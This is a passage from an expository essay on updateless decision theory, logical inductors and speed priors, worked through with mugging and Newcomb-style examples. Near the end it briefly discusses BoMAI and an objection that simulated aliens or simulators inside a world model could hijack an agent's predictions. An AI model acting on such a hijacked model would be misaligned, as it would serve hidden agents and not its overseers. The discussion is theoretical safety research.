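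We could admit only approximations that agree about what is possible, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable strings, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Neth also considers the view that the exact prior gives an agent's real probabilities and approximations are only tools for reporting them. An agent that commits to a definition and calculates as well as it can holds this view. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. This seems right about the mugging, since the agent's latest approximation determines what it does when Omega asks, whatever it has committed to.

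Even if an updateless agent could use the exact prior, convergence wouldn't settle its trade-offs between branches. If it freezes an approximation instead, it has the same problem and also loses some of its ability to learn. An agent that predicts whichever bit is likelier under its frozen p is wrong about every bit of D after the first. If a 1,000-bit program generates D, a predictor with the exact prior makes at most 1,000 mistakes, by the halving argument.

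Recomputing doesn't avoid Putnam's construction. Let p_t be the approximation that the agent uses at step t. Its predictions multiply together into a single distribution,

q(x_1 … x_n) = Π_t p_t(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

which is computable if the agent's schedule is, so some computable string defeats q as well. What recomputing does achieve is that the agent's answer to any one fixed question, such as the ratio of T's weight to R's, approaches the value on its own reference machine. Another agent with another machine may approach a different value.

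### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

In the mugging on a digit of π, we assumed that the agent gives each case probability one half. A theory of approximating agents should explain where such probabilities come from. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and refines them over time. If the language is that of Peano arithmetic, the statements include the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, claims about the output of long computations, and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities.

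The algorithm, called a logical inductor, works like a betting market. A ticket on a statement has a price between 0 and 1 and pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. A deductive process keeps adding proved statements, and traders, which are efficient programs, buy and sell tickets. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "this digit of π is even" stayed at 0.7 for every digit. About half the digits calculated so far are even, so a trader who sold a ticket on each one would gain about 0.2 per digit. To prevent this, the prices for later digits must approach one half, long before anyone has calculated those digits.

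This supplies sensible ignorance, but it doesn't supply a prior to return to. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 and knows a bit b. A much more powerful predictor does not know b. If b is 1, the agent receives a large extra reward, say $100, provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 whenever b is 0. Always taking the $10 is worth $10. Taking the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 is worth

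½ · 5 + ½ · (10 + 100) = $57.50

An agent that uses the inductor's latest prices learns to take the $10 nearly always. When b is 1, it has no control over what it would have done if b were 0, and when b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its reward. People who keep secrets face the same problem, because someone with nothing to hide may have to refuse questions so that refusing doesn't reveal when they do have a secret. A Bayesian could choose a policy using the prior probability of b, but a logical inductor's prices do not come from conditioning one original distribution, so an agent that uses them has no equivalent prior.

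### The construction from universal inductors

Universal inductors were an attempt to fill this gap. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a universal inductor as a logical inductor that receives no proved statements and whose prices form a probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning that distribution on the theorems of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, so the unconditioned distribution looks like a prior over mathematics.

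The construction splits an agent into a deductive process, which outputs logical facts, and a decision process, which chooses a policy for responding to them. For each policy, the decision process uses the universal inductor to estimate the average utility of the worlds in which it chooses that policy. It then picks the policy with the highest estimate, and the agent applies that policy to whatever facts the deductive process has output. The decision process never conditions on those facts.

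The construction fails in the mugging on a digit of π because a universal inductor represents uncertainty about which mathematical theory holds, while the agent needs uncertainty about the result of a calculation. The digits of π have a short program, while a string that matches π for a long time and then departs from it usually needs a longer one. A universal inductor that has run for long enough therefore gives high probability to the right digits, even without assuming Peano arithmetic. The agent with the exact universal prior refused to pay for the same reason.

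*Doubts about Updatelessness* works through a version in which Omega pays $2 or asks for $1, depending on a distant digit. If the agent gives probability q to the digit that brings the reward, a policy of paying is worth

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which is positive when q is above 1/3. After conditioning on enough of the earlier digits, the agent has q close to 0 or 1. If the digit brings the reward, the agent adopts the policy of paying and collects nearly $2 without ever having to pay. If the digit goes the other way, it refuses. The post regards this as the best possible outcome, since the agent gives up nothing for the sake of a world that mathematics rules out. Anyone who thinks that an agent should be updateless about mathematics will see the refusal as the failure.

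The $2 also depends on what Omega thinks the agent would do if the digit were different, which is unclear in meaning. Some traders calculate π by familiar methods, while others use undiscovered methods, random sampling, or encrypted programs that check themselves for tampering. Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics to make them all get a false digit. If Omega alters only the calculations it can recognise, an inductor dominated by traders using obscure methods still gives the true digit, concludes that it would pay, and gets the reward. An inductor dominated by traders using familiar methods accepts the false digit, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. The post concludes that the problem is unfair and that being updateless about mathematics has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

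### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Even with a suitable prior, an agent that learns mathematics would find it hard to plan ahead. In the usual toy models, the agent knows all of logic from the start, so it can choose a policy that its later selves follow without thinking. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that a bounded agent's later selves know more than its earlier self, which must choose a complicated program it doesn't fully understand and hope that the program serves its aims.

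In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed a direct way to do this with a logical inductor. For problem n, the agent runs the inductor to a much earlier stage f(n), such as log n, and uses the prices at that stage to pick the best policy from a list. Each policy is a program that takes the prices at stage n and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and takes the act that the chosen policy returns. The early prices may not cover statements about a number as large as n, so the agent estimates how well each policy does on a typical problem for which f gives the same early stage. It also occasionally picks a policy at random to learn what the others would achieve, and lengthens the list slowly enough for its estimates to keep up.

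In a mugging on a mathematical fact, the agent pays if the fact is still too hard to calculate at stage f(n). Suppose n is 1,048,576, the inductor prices the fact at one half until some stage settles it, and the fact turns out to be the one that makes Omega ask for money. The choice of f then has these effects:

| f(n) | Stage that picks the policy | Fact settled at stage 15 | Fact settled at stage 1,000 | Fact settled at stage 100,000 | Problem at which f(n) reaches 1,000 |
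|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 20 | Refuses | Pays | Pays | About 10^301 |
| √n | 1,024 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | 1,000,000 |
| n^0.9 | 262,144 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | About 2,150 |

With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent stays ignorant of the most facts, but if it takes 1,000 stages to learn that Omega keeps its promises, this knowledge will not affect its policy until problem 10^301. With f(n) = n^0.9, it learns quickly but has nearly always already calculated the fact it was supposed to ignore. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about which f to use.

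Policy selection handles several other problems if f grows slowly enough. One is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. If the agent uses only its latest prices, it can work out what the predictor has already done, so it takes both boxes whatever the opaque one holds. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty. With policy selection, the predictor can work out which policy the early stage chose, so the agent does best to choose the policy of taking one box.

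A slower f doesn't help with the Troll Bridge. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing is worth 10, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses only because it picked a policy at random. Suppose the agent could prove at stage f(n) that crossing yields 0. Its best policy would then be to stay, so if it crossed anyway it must have chosen at random, and crossing would yield 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that the claim is true if provable. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the claim itself. So for any f that keeps growing, the agent concludes at all large n that crossing yields 0, and it stops crossing. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted to cross. Demski expected the proof to bankrupt that trader, but agreed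 that someone should check.

Another commenter, Richard Ngo, suggested adding a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how the agent should use stage f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra layers help in particular cases but leave the trade-off in place, because the very early stage protects better against learning too much but also makes sillier decisions. In his view, a theorist can find the right f only by having already thought about the relevant information or by being lucky with the prior.

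#### Updating on calculations only

Some people would give up being updateless about mathematics. In the discussion of *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems*, a commenter proposed that agents should update on computations but not on observations, as our recomputing agent does. The commenter argued that such an agent never has an incentive to avoid thinking clearly and can still cooperate in common problems involving predictors. It loses in muggings on mathematical facts, but the commenter expects these to be rare.

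Soto questioned whether we can draw a sharp line between computation and observation. He was more worried that other agents might exploit an agent that always acts on its calculations, as a driver in the game of chicken can exploit the other driver by committing first. The commenter preferred some losses of this kind to the "mess" of being updateless about logic. This is reasonable for an agent that seldom meets such opponents, but the agent has to estimate from its prior how often it will meet them.

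### What to plan and what to leave for later

*UDT1.01* (2024), a series of ten posts by Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, tries to divide decisions more finely than a single f allows. Appel starts with the difficulty of planning everything. With two acts, two possible observations and ten steps, an agent has 1,023 histories to plan for and 2^1023, or about 10^308, policies to compare. If the environment can respond differently to each policy, describing it takes even more numbers than there are policies. A prior over such environments would contain a vast amount of information about who predicts whom, and writers on updateless agents rarely explain where that information comes from.

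Appel therefore distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent can write down a response in advance, from unplanned ones. Percepts are usually plannable. Unplanned observations include the numbers the agent calculates while choosing a policy, such as its estimate of how much an act in one branch affects another. A larger plan that covered these numbers would require further estimates, and the agent would have no plan for those. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a related reason to update, which is that adopting new beliefs can take less computation than comparing every policy for responding to them.

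Delaying a choice also has a benefit. Suppose one of two acts is worth 10 and the other nothing, and a calculation will show which is which. Choosing now is worth 5, and choosing after the calculation is worth 10. Appel notes that this argument assumes the later choice will be at least as good as the same choice made now. That assumption can fail against an opponent who can see a commitment but isn't clever enough to predict what the agent will decide later.

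UDT1.01, the decision rule after which Appel named the series, uses beliefs from different times for different effects of the same act:

| Effect of the act | Beliefs that the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On the future of its own branch | Its present beliefs |
| On its past, because something predicted the act | The beliefs of the earlier self whose situation the prediction affected |
| On other branches | Its latest beliefs from before it could tell which branch it was in |

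In counterfactual mugging, the agent would judge the loss of $100 by its present beliefs and the chance of $10,000 by its beliefs just before it learned how the coin landed. Older beliefs would do worse because an earlier agent would prefer to postpone the commitment until it knew more. With more recent beliefs, the agent would dismiss the other branch as unreal. A further term corrects for the special power of early commitments, which the later self would otherwise overlook. The agent adds these weighted effects together, so an unexpectedly large effect in its own branch can override a promise that its earlier self would have made.

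The rule needs estimates of how much an act affects expected utility, but not of which branches benefit or why. Appel calculates that this reduces the number of quantities to track from roughly |O|^(2n) to |O|^n, where |O| is the number of possible observations and n is the number of steps. With two possible observations and 20 steps, the number falls from about a trillion to about a million, ignoring constant factors.

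Appel also proves a kind of local optimality. Whatever mixture of decision rules the agent uses after a plannable history, adding a little of UDT1.01 improves it at least as much as adding a little of any other rule. The proof needs assumptions that Appel calls "concerningly strong", and a logical inductor could not simply supply the beliefs that the rule requires. One difficulty is that an inductor's price for a claim about a digit of π may move from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.99 before the calculation ends, and the agent would have to decide which of these prices still counts as not knowing. A coin toss avoids this problem because there is a clear last moment before the agent learns the result.

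## Speed priors and other resource-bounded priors

An agent that approximates the universal prior can't tell how much its weights still have to change, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print something at the next one. If the prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs, the agent can eventually stop running it, because any later output would count for very little. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior in 2000 and called it the speed prior.

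### Charging for running time

The speed prior builds on Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time:

Kt(x) = min_p [ ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) ]

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, so doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one more bit of program. Suppose only two programs print x. One has 20 bits and takes 2^30 steps. The other has 40 bits and takes 2^5 steps, not counting the time to read the program. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives 50 and 45, so Kt(x) is 45, although the Kolmogorov complexity of x is 20.

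Schmidhuber's report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* adapts a search procedure by Levin into an algorithm named FAST, which runs all programs side by side. In phase i, FAST runs each program of length ℓ, up to i bits, for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A program whose length plus log₂ of its running time is 45 therefore first prints its output in phase 45. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Schmidhuber thought the total probability of everything that takes FAST longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t, so he gave phase i a weight of 2^−i.

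A coin-tossing procedure generates the same prior. It tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, allows 2^i steps. It then runs the reference machine, tossing the coin for each program bit the machine reads and halving the allowance each time. The 40-bit program finishes only if the first heads takes at least 45 tosses, which has a probability of 2^−44, and all 40 bits come up right, which has a probability of 2^−40. A program's length therefore lowers its probability twice, because each extra bit must be guessed and also halves the allowance.

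Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that Schmidhuber's prior gives a program a weight of 2^−2ℓ/t, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant that counts the length once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ_{p prints x} 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x)

To generate the variant, we can toss a coin for each program bit and stop the run at a random moment, chosen so that the chance of reaching step t is 1/t. The three priors rank the two programs differently:

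| Prior | 20 bits, 2^30 steps | 40 bits, 2^5 steps | Which program weighs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 2^−20 | 2^−40 | The short one, by a factor of 2^20 |
| Schmidhuber's | 2^−69 | 2^−84 | The short one, by a factor of 2^15 |
| The 2016 variant | 2^−50 | 2^−45 | The fast one, by a factor of 2^5 |

Under both speed priors, a program's weight keeps falling as it prints more. Suppose two programs print the same string, but one takes n steps to reach bit n and the other takes n². By the millionth bit, the slower program's weight relative to the faster one's has fallen by a factor of a million, although both have printed every bit correctly. Under the universal prior, only evidence could change this ratio.

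### Prediction, and the price of the prior

Schmidhuber's own guarantee for predictions, which *The New AI* restates, assumes that a process like his prior produced the data. Filan and colleagues instead assume that the source is easy to compute. More precisely, some program must calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length (polynomial time). For n predictions, the variant's expected loss then exceeds that of a predictor who knows the source by at most

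2D + 2√(L · D)

where L is the informed predictor's expected loss and D grows at most in proportion to log n. Solomonoff's bound has the same form, but with a constant in place of D.

Suppose a deterministic source is a 20-bit program that takes n² steps to print n bits. By the halving argument, a predictor makes at most 20 mistakes over a million bits with the universal prior, at most about 60 with the variant, and at most about 80 with Schmidhuber's prior. Each further doubling of the string's length adds 2 to the limits for the two speed priors. If the program instead takes 2^n steps, those two limits always exceed the number of bits in the string, so they guarantee nothing.

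Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior predicts poorly when the source involves chance, but the question is open. For example, one program copies its input to its output, so that coin tosses produce an endless random string. The prior penalizes program length twice, and each copied bit counts as part of the program. The total weight that this program gives to all strings of length n therefore halves with every toss, and after 20 tosses only about a millionth of it is left. This fits Schmidhuber's prediction in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that apparent randomness, such as the moment at which a neutron decays, comes from a short and fast program that nobody has found yet. An updateless agent with this prior would plan mainly for worlds in which a program calculates the results of long series of coin tosses. A genuinely random coin would then no longer prevent differences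 in program length from affecting the agent's choice.

Filan and colleagues prove that we can approximate Schmidhuber's prior to any relative accuracy in time exponential in the length of the string, while their bound for the variant is doubly exponential. For a 20-bit string, ignoring smaller factors, the bounds are about 2^40 and 2^1,048,576 steps. They differ because, after k phases of FAST, the remaining programs contribute at most 2^−k to Schmidhuber's prior but may contribute nearly 2/k to the variant, which gives more weight to long programs that finish quickly.

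Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, Putnam's construction would produce a string that is also computable in polynomial time and on which a predictor using the prior is always wrong. This is a contradiction, because the predictor should make few mistakes on any string computable in polynomial time. However, if some program prints a string in polynomial time, we can calculate the predictions of Schmidhuber's prior along it in polynomial time, and those of the variant in exponential time.

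### From a computable prior to a policy

An agent that freezes an approximation to a speed prior can bound the approximation's error. If policy values lie between 0 and 1, then after seven phases of FAST, or about 1,500 instructions, the remaining programs can change a policy's value under Schmidhuber's prior by less than 0.01. For the variant, the same accuracy takes 199 phases and more than 10^60 instructions. Under either prior, a program can find a table of actions and verify that its prior value is within 0.01 of the best, which is impossible with the universal prior.

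However, a tolerance of 0.01 is nearly useless here, because any world complicated enough to contain Omega weighs far less than that. A policy within 0.01 of the best can still give the wrong answer in every realistic problem. Seven phases reach only programs of up to 7 bits. To count a world whose program has 300 bits and runs for 2^40 steps, FAST has to reach phase 340, which takes more than 10^100 instructions.

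The 2016 results cover only prediction, but the agent must also search for a policy. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps, the agent can plan by working backwards through about a million sequences of actions and percepts if the environment responds only to actions. If the environment may respond to the whole policy, the agent can't plan this way and has to compare the 10^308 policies in Appel's example. A time penalty in the prior makes each policy easier to evaluate but doesn't reduce the number of policies.

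### A predictor that takes too long

In the mugging where program lengths determine how the coin falls, world T, where Omega asks for $100, has a 300-bit program. World R, where Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid, has a 304-bit program. Under a prior that depends only on length, the agent pays, because the 4-bit difference is below the threshold of about 6.64 bits. Now suppose that T takes 2^40 steps and R takes 2^60, because Omega predicts the agent by simulating it together with its surroundings.

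| Prior | Weight of T relative to R | Advantage of paying, in units of R's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 16 | 8,400 |
| The 2016 variant | 2^24 | About −1.7 billion |
| Schmidhuber's | 2^28 | About −27 billion |

With the variant, the agent refuses unless Omega offers more than about $1.7 billion. If the two programs were equally long, the agent would pay only if R took less than 100 times as many steps as T.

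A time penalty therefore biases the agent against responding to predictors whenever prediction requires a detailed simulation, whereas a change of reference machine can shift the decision at random. An Omega that judged the agent by a simple rule might be just as accurate and take few extra steps, and the agent would pay it. It is hard to see why the method of prediction should matter to an agent that cares only about the money.

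If world programs call the agent as a subroutine, as in Dai's format, their running time includes the agent's. Suppose that some world hurts the agent whatever it does. A policy that wastes a billion steps before answering there slows the world down and so lowers its weight, which gives the policy a higher prior value than one that gives the same answer at once. The prior therefore depends on the policy. A designer could prevent this by counting every call to the agent as the same number of steps. But a predictor that only calls the agent would then have almost no counted running time, and the speed penalty would apply only to predictors that also simulate something else.

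#### Large universes and costly simulators

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* concludes that if later states are no harder to compute than earlier ones, the probability that our universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^−n. Size has a similar effect, since a world with a million times as many cells takes about a million times as many steps to update. A universe that takes 10^100 times as long to compute as another loses about 332 bits. In ordinary learning, 332 observations that are each twice as likely in the slower universe make up for this loss, but in a trade-off between branches the loss remains.

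The penalty does solve one problem with the universal prior, under which utilities without an upper limit can make the prior value infinite or undefined. Suppose that utility is the number of happy lives and that each life takes at least one step to compute. A world's utility then can't exceed its running time t, so its term in the variant's prior value, 2^−ℓ · U/t, is at most 2^−ℓ, and the whole sum is at most 1. However, a universe with a million times as many people also takes about a million times as many steps, so these factors cancel, and saving everyone in the large universe counts for no more than saving everyone in the small one. The bound also fails if utility can be any number a program prints, since printing 2^1000 takes only about a thousand steps.

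The simulators that worry critics of the universal prior also lose weight under the variant, because they must compute their own universe as well as ours. But the penalty in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If their program is 1,000 bits shorter than one that computes our universe directly, it keeps its advantage unless it takes more than 10^301 times as many steps.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) penalises memory use instead. It analyses BoMAI, a design for an agent that learns to maximise reward, and proves that a suitable penalty will probably, in time, exclude models of the world that use a lot of memory. It has to assume that the harmful models are among these. If each extra bit of memory multiplied a model's weight by 0.99, for example, a model that needed 100,000 more bits than its rival would lose about 1,450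 bits of weight, enough to outweigh the simulators' 1,000.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen awarded prizes for objections to BoMAI. One, by Paul Christiano, was that simulated aliens could turn a simple model of the world into a fast approximation of it. Writing out the approximation in full might take a very long program, but a short program containing intelligent beings could arrive at it by reasoning and still be reasonably fast. This objection seems serious if such beings take little computation to simulate, but nobody knows whether they do.

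#### Why a slow world should count for less

Schmidhuber's argument for the time penalty treats our universe as the output of a computation. A "Great Programmer" who wanted to compute all universes would choose the fastest method, and would be less likely to undertake a search the more computation it required. On this view, the weights are beliefs about which universes somebody has had the computing resources to run. If nobody is running our universe, the argument gives no reason to think a slow universe less likely than a fast one.

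An agent might instead adopt a speed prior because it can compute one with its limited resources. Those limits might justify leaving a slow world out of a calculation for now, but an updateless agent that freezes the prior would keep neglecting that world even after it had time to consider it. Treating the prior's weights as degrees of concern doesn't help either, since the agent would then care less about people because their world takes longer to compute.

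### Time on which machine?

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* holds that if our universe came from the coin-tossing procedure on some unknown machine, using our own machine instead would make no essential difference. This is true up to a constant factor if each machine can imitate the other with a fixed proportional slowdown, but Filan and colleagues assume only that imitation takes polynomial time. If a second machine squares every running time, T takes 2^80 steps and R takes 2^120, so the time penalty on R relative to T grows from 20 bits to 40. No constant limits this effect, because it grows with the running time, whereas a compiler adds at most a constant number of bits to a program's length.

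Even simple tasks take different times on different machines. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) gives the example of checking that a string consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. A machine with one tape can do this by repeatedly crossing off every other zero and every other one, which takes on the order of N log N steps for N symbols. A machine with two tapes can copy the zeros to the second tape and match them against the ones in about N steps. For a million symbols, the logarithm is about 20, which adds 4.3 bits to the running-time penalty on the one-tape machine. If R's program alone depended on such a task, and the other running times were equal, these extra bits would raise a 4-bit difference between T and R to 8.3 bits and change the agent's answer.

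Parallel machines change the ranking much more. If the reference machine updates every cell of a grid in one step, a large universe takes no longer to simulate than a small one. Whether size reduces a world's weight therefore depends on whether the designer counts total work or only elapsed time.

A time penalty does not rule out dogmatic priors either. Leike's construction uses copies of environments that punish any departure from a chosen policy. If that policy is easy to compute, such as always pulling the left lever, the copies take hardly longer to run than the originals, so a machine that favoured the copies would still trap the agent.

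### Fixed limits and circuits

Some computable priors exclude worlds that take too much computation. Filan and colleagues describe a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which requires choosing two limits in advance. One limits how many bits of a program the source may use for a string of a given length, and the other limits how long the calculation may take. For suitable limits, a single prior that takes polynomial time to compute predicts every source within them. But if the time limit is n² steps, the prior need not learn a source that takes n³, however much data arrives. The 2016 variant doesn't require choosing limits in advance, but it takes far longer to compute.

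*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* mentions a computable prior built on a bounded form of Kolmogorov complexity, and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a fixed-length speed prior so that a computer can evaluate it in finite time. Limits like these affect an updateless agent more sharply than a gradual penalty does. If the prior counts only programs that finish within 2^50 steps, then R, which takes 2^60 steps, has zero weight, and no offer from Omega can make the agent pay, whereas with the variant a large enough offer always could.

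Other mixtures restrict which models they include. Context tree weighting, which Veness and colleagues used in a 2011 approximation of AIXI, averages over models in which the next bit depends on at most the previous D bits. With D = 5, it averages over 458,330 ways to choose which earlier bits matter in which circumstances, without listing them. An agent with D = 50 can't represent an Omega that remembers a refusal from a hundred bits ago, so it has no reason to build a reputation for paying. In a single mugging it refuses, as AIXI does, because its models respond only to actions the agent has taken.

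We could also measure a world by the number of logic gates in the circuit that computes it. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that running time alone can't supply a prior. Infinitely many Turing machines stop within ten steps, since they may differ only in parts they never use, so equally fast machines can't all have the same positive weight. Only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates and inputs, so the gate count also serves as a measure of description length, and the weights can add up to 1.

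The resulting penalty is far harsher than Levin's. A circuit has no loops, so a world that repeats one operation a million times needs a million copies of it. Each gate adds roughly a bit or more to the penalty, whereas under Kt each doubling of the running time adds one bit. If T needs a million gates and R needs 2^20 times as many, R's penalty is about a trillion bits larger, and the reward that would persuade the agent to pay Omega has more than 300 billion digits. A circuit of fixed size also accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, so a prior over such circuits gives no weight to any world that lasts longer. A designer can use a separate circuit for each length, but must then specify how the circuits relate. If a program does this, the designer must also choose weights for its length and running time.
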